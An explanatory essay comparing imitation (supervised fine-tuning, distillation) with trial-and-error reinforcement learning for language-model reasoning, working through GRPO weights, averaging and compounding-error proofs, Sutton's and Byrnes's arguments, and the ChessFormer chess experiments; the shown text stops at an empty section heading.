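# Imitation versus discovery as routes to machine reasoning: do human demonstrations cap performance at human level?

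## Two ways to train a reasoner, and three meanings of "human level"

Developers can train a model to solve reasoning problems in two broad ways. In imitation, they train it to reproduce worked solutions, mostly written by people. In discovery, the model makes many attempts, an automatic check marks each one right or wrong, and training reinforces those that passed. Researchers disagree over whether imitation limits a model to the level of the people it copies, whether discovery takes it further, and how much of what discovery achieves was already present after imitation. The dispute is mostly about language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, but some of the evidence comes from board games.

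### What a language model outputs

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, write in this form:

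p(answer | problem) = p(token 1 | problem) × p(token 2 | problem, token 1) × …

The sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. It divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose a model about to write the answer to a sum gives "77" a probability of 0.7 and "78" a probability of 0.3. At temperature 1 it writes "77" 70% of the time, and at temperature 0.5 it does so 84% of the time. At 0.1 it writes "78" only about twice in ten thousand draws. A higher temperature gives the variety that trial and error needs.

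Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Asked for the capital of France, for example, it might continue with more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). "Reasoning" has a fairly modest meaning in this field. *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Raschka) defines it as producing intermediate steps before a final answer. The text of those steps is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

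### Copying a written solution

A demonstration is an example of behaviour for the model to reproduce, and whoever or whatever produced it is the demonstrator. One of Lambert's sample problems is to add up all the prime numbers below 20. Suppose a teacher writes out the solution: 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17 + 19 = 77. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual form of imitation after pretraining, runs the model over this solution and records, at each token, the probability that the model gave to what the teacher actually wrote. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, adds up the negative logarithms:

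loss = −[log p(token 1 | problem) + log p(token 2 | problem, token 1) + …]

A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss. A token at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.61, so the penalty is largest where the teacher wrote a token the model had given a low probability. Pretraining uses the same loss, as Lambert notes. In fine-tuning, developers leave the problem's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write solutions rather than problems.

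The formula does not depend on whether 77 is correct. If the teacher had counted 1 as a prime and written 78, training would have raised the probability of 78 in the same way. With many demonstrators, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. If 70% of the written solutions end in 77 and 30% in 78, a perfect imitator sampling at temperature 1 gets the sum wrong 30% of the time, as often as its demonstrators do.

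### Rewarding attempts that pass a check

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, defines discovery as making varied attempts, evaluating them and keeping those that work. For language models, its main form is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which many papers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It needs a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a result is right. For the sum of primes, a few lines of code extract the final answer and compare it with 77. For a programming task, the verifier runs the model's program against tests and, in the simplest version, returns a reward of 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the model to raise the average reward over its own attempts.

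A widely used rule for doing so is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning models, as *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the sum of primes. One adds the numbers in order and reaches 77. Another pairs them up (19 + 11, 17 + 13, 7 + 3, 5 + 2) and also reaches 77. The other six are wrong because some count 1 as a prime, some forget 2, and one makes an addition error.

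The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each attempt receives a weight, which the literature calls its advantage:

weight = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

This gives (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 for a correct attempt and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 for a wrong one. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct attempts, with a strength proportional to 1.73, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the six wrong ones, with a strength proportional to 0.58. Two further terms restrain the step. One limits how much a single update can gain by changing an attempt's probability, and the other penalises drift from an earlier reference copy of the model.

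With right-or-wrong rewards, the weights depend only on p, the share of attempts that succeeded. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives them as √((1 − p)/p) for a correct attempt and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. For groups of eight attempts, the weights are as follows.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Weight on each correct attempt | Weight on each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no correct attempts | 0 |
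| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no wrong attempts |

When only one attempt in a group succeeds, training strongly reinforces it, which is useful on hard problems. But when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from the correctness reward. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G attempts contains both outcomes as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is now the model's chance of success on a single attempt. For groups of eight, a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time yields a usable group 90% of the time. A problem that it solves once in a hundred attempts yields one only 8% of the time, and a problem that it never solves yields none. Many developers therefore filter their training problems beforehand, and Lambert reports that they keep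 those the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. The starting model's abilities come largely from imitation, so imitation strongly influences where trial and error can begin. Problems that were out of reach at first may become solvable as the model improves on easier ones.

Imitation raises the probability of the teacher's written solution even if the model would not have produced it in a million attempts. GRPO can only act on text that the model has already generated, but it reinforces the pairing trick, which the teacher never wrote down, and acts directly on the model's own mistakes. Fine-tuning on the teacher's solution makes those mistakes less likely only by making that solution more likely.

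The reward also doesn't depend on how an attempt reached its answer. An attempt that wrongly counts 1 as a prime and then makes an addition error that lowers the total by 1 still ends at 77, and it earns the same +1.73 as an attempt with sound reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question at temperature 1. That comes to about 5.3 million attempts, and nobody had to write out a solution for any of them. The run still needed problems, correct answers and test cases, so this method reduces the human contribution but doesn't eliminate it. The reward also had a component for putting the reasoning between the required tags, but none for the content of the reasoning.

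Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that under repeated GRPO updates with a penalty for drift, a model's probability of success converges to a value that is higher than its starting probability and depends on it. The theorem is about how often a model succeeds, which can increase simply because the model repeats a method it already used occasionally. Lambert describes RLVR similarly, as making behaviours that worked only occasionally in the base model robust.

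### Expert iteration and distillation

Expert iteration is a simpler relative of GRPO that uses no negative weights. The model generates many solutions to each problem, the verifier discards the wrong ones, and developers fine-tune the model on the rest. The cycle then repeats with the improved model. In Singh and colleagues' version, every round of fine-tuning starts from the original base model, to limit how far the model drifts from it. For the eight attempts above, expert iteration gives the two correct solutions a weight of 1 and the six wrong ones a weight of 0.

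The variants differ mainly in how they find solutions worth keeping. Singh and colleagues trace the name to work by Anthony and colleagues in 2017, which used tree search to produce better examples than the model could alone. The Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 method, took one solution per problem. If that solution failed, it showed the model the correct answer and had it write a justification. In preliminary trials, Singh and colleagues found that having the model justify a given answer substantially increased the number of solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning. They settled on random sampling followed by a correctness check.

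Expert iteration has features of both routes. It uses the same token-by-token loss as imitation, but trains on text that the model itself generated and a verifier selected. We therefore can't tell from the loss function alone whether a model learned by imitation or by discovery. We also need to know where the training text came from and what selected it.

The same caution applies to distillation, in which a model imitates another, usually stronger, model. Raschka sorts DeepSeek's releases by training method. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, on top of its base model. R1, the flagship, went through both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The smaller "distilled" models learned to reason purely by copying R1's output. A distilled model could outperform every person whose solutions went into its training, but that wouldn't show that imitating people is enough,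 because the model it copied had already learned by trial and error.

### Three readings of "human level"

The claim that imitation stops at human level depends on which humans set the level. It may be the average demonstrator, so that a model trained on a thousand people's solutions does about as well as a typical one of them. It may be the best demonstrator, in which case a model must outperform the strongest individual in its data to refute the claim. Or the level may be everything people know, including knowledge that never entered the training data, in which case only a result or method that no person had would refute the claim.

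Papers do not always state which meaning of "human level" their comparisons support. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% with a vote among several sampled answers. The human benchmark is the competitors' average score. Beating it is a substantial achievement, but it does not show that the model matches the strongest competitors or that any of its solutions were new to mathematics. The competitors were also not the model's demonstrators.

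Two researchers could agree on how well a model plays chess and still disagree about whether imitation caps it at human level, because they mean different things by "human level". In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model purely to imitate game transcripts and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the dataset. Suppose such a model learns from amateurs' games and beats all of them, but still loses to a grandmaster. It is a counterexample to the claim that imitation cannot exceed the humans it learns from if that claim refers to the best demonstrator, but it is no evidence against the claim if it refers to everything people know about chess.

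### Four views, and models that mix both routes

Some researchers argue that a model trained by imitation cannot outperform its demonstrators, because copying human solutions keeps it from exploring better ones. Others argue that it can, for instance because sampling at low temperature brings out what most of the demonstrators got right. A more ambitious claim is that discovery through trial and error removes the limit, because a verifier rewards any solution that works, including one that no person has thought of. Sceptics argue that outcome rewards only make the model more likely to produce solutions it already learned through imitation. They use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, to measure what the base model could already do.

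These views are hard to test because developers train most current reasoning models both ways. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on thousands of example traces, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it on filtered outputs (about 800,000 samples, by Lambert's account), and then applied reinforcement learning again. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes a newer recipe behind models such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Developers fine-tune a general model, train a set of specialists from it with further fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning, and distil the specialists into one model. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have not published their full recipes.

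Even R1-Zero, the usual example of reasoning without demonstrations, skipped only the supervised fine-tuning stage. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already learned by imitation from a vast body of text, and its initial AIME score of 15.6% came from that training.

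## The view that imitation stops at its demonstrators

The loss in supervised fine-tuning measures how closely a model matches its demonstrators and does not measure whether they were right. Researchers who think imitation stops at human level argue that if training never favours a better answer than the one in the data, nothing pushes the model past the people who wrote the data, and this can be proved in an idealised setting.

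### An exact copy scores the average

Zhang and colleagues trained the chess model that could outplay everyone in its data, but they also proved that an exact copy cannot do so. They consider k demonstrators. For each problem x, one of them, picked at random with equal chances, supplies a solution y. Demonstrator i gives solution y with probability fᵢ(y | x), so the data follow the average of the demonstrators' probabilities:

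f̄(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)] / k

The model has unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit any pattern in them, so training turns it into f̄ exactly.

Now give every solution a reward r(x, y), which might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score R of a demonstrator, or of the model, is its expected reward on a set of test problems. An expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, so averaging the probabilities also averages the scores:

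R(model) = [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] / k ≤ the largest R(fᵢ)

An average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term only if all the demonstrators score the same.

Suppose three teachers take a test that is half algebra and half geometry. Each percentage is the share of problems a teacher gets right.

| | Algebra | Geometry | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Teacher B | 20% | 80% | 50% |
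| Teacher C | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Exact copy of all three | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On an algebra problem, the copy answers like each teacher a third of the time, so its chance of being right is (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 3, or 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for geometry. The copy therefore scores 50% on the whole test, which is the mean of the teachers' scores (70%, 50% and 30%) and 20 points below Teacher A's. More solutions from the same three teachers would not raise this score. Adding a fourth teacher as weak as C would lower it to 45%, even though the data would still include A's good solutions.

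The proof works for any reward function, because the reward plays no part in training. It also works for long solutions, if y stands for the whole text and the model has learned the probabilities of whole texts. The ceiling it gives is lower than "no better than the best demonstrator", since an exact copy only matches the average demonstrator.

Its assumptions are restrictive, though. Suppose Teacher A had written all the algebra solutions and Teacher B all the geometry solutions. A model that copied them exactly would get 90% of the algebra and 80% of the geometry right, for 85% overall, and beat every teacher. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result may fail if demonstrators don't contribute equally to every kind of problem, and they leave that case to later work. The proof also assumes that the model samples from exactly the probabilities it learned, which it doesn't do at a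 low sampling temperature. Their chess models passed the best rating in their data only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts.

They also assume that the test resembles the training data, and they say that extending the framework to reasoning would require dropping this assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a cap for a model that faces unfamiliar problems. It does show that a better-than-human imitator must get its advantage from something other than faithfully copying an evenly mixed crowd.

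### How small errors compound

Real models copy their demonstrators inexactly, and an older result from robotics and control shows how an inexact copy can perform far worse than its demonstrator. A demonstration contains only the situations the demonstrator got into. A careful driver stays in the lane, so recordings of careful driving contain almost nothing about how to get back from the verge. A copy that drifts towards the verge is in a situation its training never covered, so it is likely to make another mistake.

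Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance, at each step, that the copy departs from what the demonstrator would have done in a familiar situation. In the worst case, one slip takes it into unfamiliar territory for good, and every step from then on costs 1. The chance that it has slipped by step t is at most tε. Over a task of T steps, the expected cost is therefore at most

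ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1) / 2

which grows with the square of the task's length. With ε at one in a thousand, a 100-step task costs 4.9 on average and a 200-step task costs 18.8. If the copy could return to familiar ground straight after each slip, the costs would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

For a language model, each token is a step. Textbook solutions seldom include a mistake that the writer then notices, so a model trained on them has few examples of what to write after its own mistakes.

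Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Developers train a copy, let it act, and record the situations it gets into. They ask the demonstrator what to do in each one, add the answers to the dataset and train again. After several rounds, the data cover the copy's own mistakes. As long as the demonstrator could recover from any single slip with limited extra loss, the expected loss grows in proportion to T rather than to its square. The method needs a demonstrator who stays on call, which is expensive when the demonstrator is a mathematician and the copy produces millions of attempts. Outcome-based reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own attempts, but it replaces the demonstrator's advice with a verifier's mark.

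Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, questioned whether plain imitation needs the remedy. The quadratic formula holds ε fixed as the task gets longer, but a longer demonstration also contains more steps to learn from. If one model handles every step and can represent the demonstrator's behaviour, these extra steps reduce the error at each step. They showed that if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, training with the usual logarithmic loss makes the chance of departing from that behaviour anywhere in the task shrink with the number of complete demonstrations, and that this chance need not grow with the task's length.

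A departure from the demonstrator can then lose at most the total reward at stake. For a mathematics answer marked right or wrong, that total is 1, whether the solution has ten lines or a thousand. If each step is scored separately, the total grows with T, and the loss grows only in proportion, as with DAgger. They also show that, without further assumptions about the demonstrator, consulting the demonstrator during training does not in general improve on this.

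So compounding error is a weaker objection to language models than its reputation suggests. It also doesn't imply a ceiling at human level, because Ross and Bagnell and their critics all measure how far the imitator falls short of the demonstrator. At best, their guarantees limit that shortfall to nearly zero.

### What the human record lacks

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Sutton make a broader argument about the data themselves. They accept that imitating people reproduces many human abilities competently, but claim that imitation on its own "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. They mostly use human level in its highest sense, meaning everything that people collectively know.

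Their first reason is the limited supply of useful data. Only data better than what a strong model already produces can improve it, and they argue that developers have used up most such human text or soon will. A fixed method of generating artificial data runs into the same problem once the model outgrows it. Learning from experience avoids the problem because a stronger agent attempts harder things and so generates more useful data. Their example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems in a formal language that software can check. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more through trial and error.

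Silver and Sutton also assert that progress from supervised learning alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement. Later progress can't show whether they are right, because developers now add reinforcement learning to most reasoning models. A shortage of data would slow the progress of models trained by imitation, but it wouldn't cap them at any particular level. A model that had learned everything people have written might already hold more knowledge than any one person.

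Their second reason is that a model trained on human thought also learns its mistakes. They suggest that an agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits in things, one from 1,000 years ago in theistic terms, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without that contact with the world, they argue, an agent would only repeat what people already believe.

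This argument also limits how much low-temperature sampling can achieve. Suppose 80% of an era's writings on falling bodies say that heavy ones fall faster. A model that copies these writings exactly repeats the error 80% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it does so 94% of the time, because a lower temperature amplifies the majority view. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a study of how imitators can outperform their sources, states that low temperature removes errors only if they are uncorrelated, meaning that different authors make different mistakes. The errors of an era don't meet this condition, because they are shared almost by definition.

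The historical examples fit the argument less well than they seem to. Silver and Sutton's last example is the quantum mechanics of 50 years ago, which physicists still use. The writings of any age also include dissent and puzzling observations, from which a model might conceivably work out that the majority is wrong. All the examples come from physics, where better theories usually needed new observations. In mathematics, reasoning alone can reveal an error, so the case for contact with the physical world is weaker there, though a system still needs some way to check proofs.

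The argument also applies to how a model thinks. Early work on reasoning traces had models imitate human chains of thought, but Silver and Sutton consider it very unlikely that human language is the best medium for computation. They argue that a system that learned how to think from experience could find a more efficient one. They report that AlphaProof proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, but it used a formal language and a proof checker that people designed.

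Their third reason is that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human knowledge, so no dataset of human work can contain them. That is true, but it doesn't show that an imitator cannot make discoveries. Most paragraphs a language model writes are not in its training data either, and a new proof may be an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar steps. The argument needs a further premise, for instance that an imitator cannot tell the rare arrangement that works from the many that don't.

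Silver and Sutton want to keep the breadth that language models gained from human text and combine it with earlier reinforcement learning systems' ability to discover things for themselves. They concede that those earlier systems mastered games and simulations with precisely defined rewards but failed to move on to open-ended problems. Sutton was less conciliatory in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he rejected the host's suggestion that imitation might be a good starting point for learning from experience. AlphaProof fits that position poorly, because it started from a hundred thousand human proofs.

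### Novel or good, but not both

Sutton supplies the missing premise in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded talk posted on 31 May 2026. He begins with an old joke about a reviewer who calls a piece of research both novel and good, then adds that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. Sutton thinks this describes generative AI exactly. He argues that the quality of a language model's good output comes from the people who wrote the source material, while its novel output comes from randomness. In a factual answer, we call that novel output a hallucination. Readers welcome novelty in fiction, but the internet is too large for anyone to know how closely a generated story resembles something a person wrote.

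He sees no harm in this for most uses. A mimic can be valuable if it is faster or cheaper than the thing it mimics. But science and mathematics need results that are both new and right.

The missing element is discovery, whose three steps Sutton calls variation, evaluation and selective retention. He credits the idea to earlier writers, including the psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1960 described creative thought as blind variation followed by selective retention. Natural selection works this way, and so does an animal that repeats whatever got it food. Sutton adds that the variation is always partly informed and partly blind. A good scientist doesn't choose theories at random, but there would be nothing to discover if the scientist already knew where the answer was.

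A generative model has the first step, because sampling produces different outputs each time, but it lacks the second. In Sutton's account, a model trained by supervised learning can't evaluate its outputs while it is running, so it can't retain the best ones. A good new idea "flickers into existence" and is lost. A person can supply the evaluation by generating twenty pictures and keeping the best, in which case the person and the model together have carried out a discovery. The more important case for Sutton is a clear objective that the system itself can apply, such as checkmate or a finished proof.

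The picture example weakens his own slogan. If a person can find a good new picture among twenty, the model must have produced something both new and good. Outputs also don't divide easily into random ones and ones that come from the data, because every sampled token is a random draw from probabilities that the data shaped. A model can take fifty plausible steps in a row and arrive at a solution nobody has written.

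A narrower version of the view still holds, in which a pure imitator is limited because it can't identify its best outputs. Suppose a model writes a valid proof of an open conjecture once in 10,000 attempts. A mathematician who reads a handful of its attempts will almost certainly see only failures, while a proof checker that tests 10,000 has a 63% chance of finding a valid proof. The model's output is equally novel in both cases, but without the checker a valid proof would probably go unnoticed. The inability to identify good new outputs matters most when they are rare.

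Sutton exempts several systems that he says have found things both novel and good: AlphaGo, AlphaZero, the racing program GT Sophy, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, AlphaProof, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, and a reinforcement learning system that assigns cars to passengers for a ride-hailing company. He also allows that developers have augmented some language models so that they no longer rely on supervised learning alone, but says the limitation still applies to the extent that they rely on it.

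That qualification matters because Claude Code runs on a language model, and language models get most of their knowledge from imitating text. By exempting it, Sutton concedes that a system with an imitative core can make discoveries once it can run programs and see whether they work. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* interprets the exemption broadly, to include language models combined with search, verifiers, tools or reinforcement learning, and leaves open how far such systems can go beyond tasks with clear tests. Sutton's criticism is therefore aimed at models that only imitate, and few of the systems that people now use for mathematics or programming are of that kind.

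### Goldberg's reply, and the case of AlphaFold

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University who works on language processing, replied that training includes evaluation. At every update, the training procedure compares the model's predictions with the data and changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error. It keeps weights that predict well and changes the others. Sutton's claim that supervised learning has no evaluation step looks wrong when one considers the whole of training rather than a single run of the finished model.

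Sutton anticipated part of this. In the talk he says that backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to change each weight, makes deterministic updates, so it can't vary anything once training is under way. He acknowledges that the random starting weights supply some variation. His group's modified version, continual backpropagation, occasionally resets a little-used unit to small random weights so that the variation continues. But if ordinary training has some variation at the start and an error measure throughout, it contains a weak form of all three steps.

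Supervised learning selects a way of predicting. A network trained on sums may learn a procedure for addition that nobody described in the data, and then solve sums that the data never included. In that sense supervised learning can discover something. Goldberg is right that evaluation takes place, but in ordinary imitation it rewards predicting the demonstrators' answers more accurately, even when those answers are wrong.

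His second point is harder for Sutton to answer. AlphaFold is on Sutton's own list of discoverers, but it learned largely by supervision. DeepMind trained the second version mainly to reproduce protein structures that laboratories had already measured. It also used a trained network to predict structures for other proteins, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores and added them to the training data. That is a modest form of selective retention, but the confidence scores came from supervised learning. The finished system predicted the shapes of proteins that nobody had measured, and many of those predictions turned out to be accurate.

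AlphaFold, however, learned from experimental results, which were not limited by any biologist's skill at guessing protein shapes. It therefore does not show that a system can surpass people by copying them. Sutton's talk does not distinguish between supervised learning on measurements and supervised learning on human judgements. A system trained on measurements can exceed human ability, as AlphaFold did. The averaging proof and the argument about past errors address training on human judgements. Language models fall somewhere between the two, since their training text contains plenty of opinions but also tables of measurements, chess results and the outputs of computer programs.

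Sutton's point about running models is also too strong. Training text includes people marking homework, reviewing code and finding holes in proofs, and a model that imitates this text can produce evaluations of its own answers. Whether those evaluations are reliable enough to pick out a new result has to be tested, and can't be inferred from the lack of an explicit evaluation step in supervised learning.

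Even research on how imitation can succeed does not cover discovery. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* describes three ways for an imitator to outperform its sources but acknowledges that its framework doesn't capture "skill discovery". Zhang and colleagues caution that their chess result is not evidence that a model can produce solutions no human expert could devise. These researchers do not claim to have refuted Sutton on the highest reading of "human level".

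### Can a system learn to learn by imitation?

Another argument concerns learning after release, when most language models' weights stay fixed. According to the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutton's position is that language models can't learn on the job, and that a system that could would need no separate training phase. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed, Sutton complains that "continual learning" would once have been redundant, because all learning was continual. He puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network had learned, "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

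Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has turned this into an argument about imitation, claiming that it can't teach a system how to keep learning. A program might learn a complicated game over millions of rounds, changing its weights after each one, so that its play at round five million depends on everything it learned before. A second model could be trained to imitate the program's play up to round one million, then asked to continue the record with its weights frozen. To match the program at round five million, it would have to reproduce what the program discovers over the next four million rounds. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to do that is to run the learning algorithm itself and actually update the weights. A model that did so would be learning through that algorithm rather than through its imitation of the earlier rounds.

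One objection is that a language model can learn from the text in its context without changing its weights. For example, it can often use a new notation correctly after seeing a few examples. Byrnes thinks this kind of learning soon reaches its limit. He expects a model to fail when given a large set of interrelated concepts that appeared nowhere in training, because he thinks fluent use of a concept requires having it in the weights. He doesn't think a longer context can substitute for that, so he concludes that a group of language models sealed off for the equivalent of a century could not invent new fields of science.

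Some experiments suggest that a model can improve on the demonstrators it imitates. Laskin and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded the whole learning history of reinforcement learning programs on many small tasks, from early mistakes to competent play. They trained a model to predict each next action from the history before it. Because the actions in the records improve over time, predicting them well requires predicting the improvement. On new tasks, the model got better from one episode to the next with its weights fixed, and it needed fewer attempts than the programs it had copied. Research on in-context reinforcement learning has since pursued the same idea in other settings.

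This refutes the claim in its bluntest form, since a model did learn by imitation how to improve. But the tasks were narrow. In one, an agent searched a dark room for a goal whose position changed from task to task. A model can do well there by learning to search and then remember where the goal was, which is much easier than building up new concepts over years. Byrnes has read several papers in this line of work and is scathing about them. He thinks the central idea doesn't really work and that the papers oversell their results. The experiments don't test his main claim, because none runs for anything like the millions of steps he has in mind.

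Byrnes extends his argument to discovery as developers currently practise it, because outcome-based reinforcement learning also produces a model whose weights stop changing when training stops. If he is right, a model that learned by trial and error in training is no better able to keep learning afterwards than one that learned from textbooks.

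## The view that imitation can pass its demonstrators

The averaging proof assumes that the model copies its demonstrators' probabilities exactly, samples from them unchanged, and faces problems on which every demonstrator had equal weight. Researchers who think imitation can surpass its demonstrators drop one or more of these assumptions. Some also argue that texts contain better answers than their writers could have given on demand, so even a model that imitated the text exactly would outperform the writers.

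### Voting at low temperature

At a temperature near zero, a model gives its most probable answer, which is the one that would win a vote among its demonstrators. When demonstrators make different mistakes, their votes for wrong answers are split, while those who are right all give the same answer. The right answer can then win without a majority, for example with 20% of the vote if no other answer has more than 10%.

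Suppose equally skilled demonstrators take a test with equal numbers of two kinds of question. On the first kind, 60% of their answers are right, and eight different wrong answers get 5% each. On the second kind, 30% are right, 50% give the same wrong answer, and the other 20% are spread over four more wrong answers. A model that copied these proportions exactly would score as follows.

| Sampling temperature | Scattered errors | Shared error | Whole test |
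|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 26% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 11% | 56% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the demonstrators' own score of 45%. Always choosing the most probable answer scores 50%, which beats every demonstrator. This method gets every question of the first kind right, because the demonstrators' errors there are scattered, and every question of the second kind wrong, because the errors there are shared. An intermediate temperature does best on this test, because it removes most of the scattered errors and still leaves the right answer some chance on the second kind of question.

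The result also depends on the mix of questions. If fewer than three in seven were of the first kind, the most probable answers would score below the demonstrators. No one can tell from the answers alone which kind a question is, because a widely shared error looks the same as agreement on the truth.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model outscores its best demonstrator at every sampling temperature below some threshold if and only if its most probable answers outscore that demonstrator. In their simplest case, a single demonstrator usually gives the right answer but sometimes picks at random. A model that copies this person and samples at a low enough temperature leaves out the random picks, and so outperforms the demonstrator.

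In another case, each expert knows a different part of a subject and guesses at the rest. With five experts and four options per question, each expert knows a fifth of the answers and scores 40% once lucky guesses are included. On any given question, one expert gives the right option and the other four spread their guesses evenly. A model that imitates all five therefore assigns 40% probability to the right option and 20% to each wrong one, so its most probable answer is always right.

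Long solutions complicate this, because a model at low temperature picks the most probable next token, which may not lead to the most probable final answer. For example, 40% of the written solutions to a sum might use method A and all reach the right answer, 77. The other 60% might use method B, with a third of those reaching 77 and the rest reaching 78. Then 60% of all the solutions would end in 77, but a model that always picks the most probable token would start on method B and end at 78. Developers can avoid this by sampling many complete solutions and taking the most common final answer, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero's higher AIME score.

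### ChessFormer

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory with ChessFormer, a set of models with 50 million parameters each. They took the training games from Lichess, a free online chess site where people played about a billion games between January and October 2023. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each model received games as strings of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. The transcripts included the result of each game but not the players' ratings, the board positions or the rules of chess.

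Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine with adjustable strength. The researchers had first rated these levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 on the Lichess scale by running them against Maia bots, which imitate human players of known ratings. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, roughly 500 and 200 points above the highest-rated players in their data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

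The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the model capped at 1000 and compared each move it played with 100 it might have played at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, low temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. In many positions it made little difference, but in some it added more than 5 percentage points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. This pattern fits the voting explanation, since amateurs often play reasonably until they blunder, and different amateurs blunder in different ways.

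Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. For positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, they measured how evenly players spread their choices over the legal moves. The choices became less varied as the rating cap rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. If so, 1500-rated players largely share the same weaknesses, which a vote can't remove.

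This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Most middlegame positions occur only once in the data, so the measure covers mainly openings and endgames, and there were only three models to compare. The two successful models also stopped at around 1500, which may be the limit for a model of this size that isn't given the board position. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

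The researchers also tested language models of 163 million to 7 billion parameters on reading comprehension and found that lower temperatures improved their scores. This suggests that removing noise helps outside chess too, but the researchers did not compare the models with the people whose writing was used to train them. The chess result is the clearer counterexample to a cap at the best demonstrator's level, though the chess models, rated about 1500, played only as well as an ordinary amateur.

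### Selecting specialists and combining what they know

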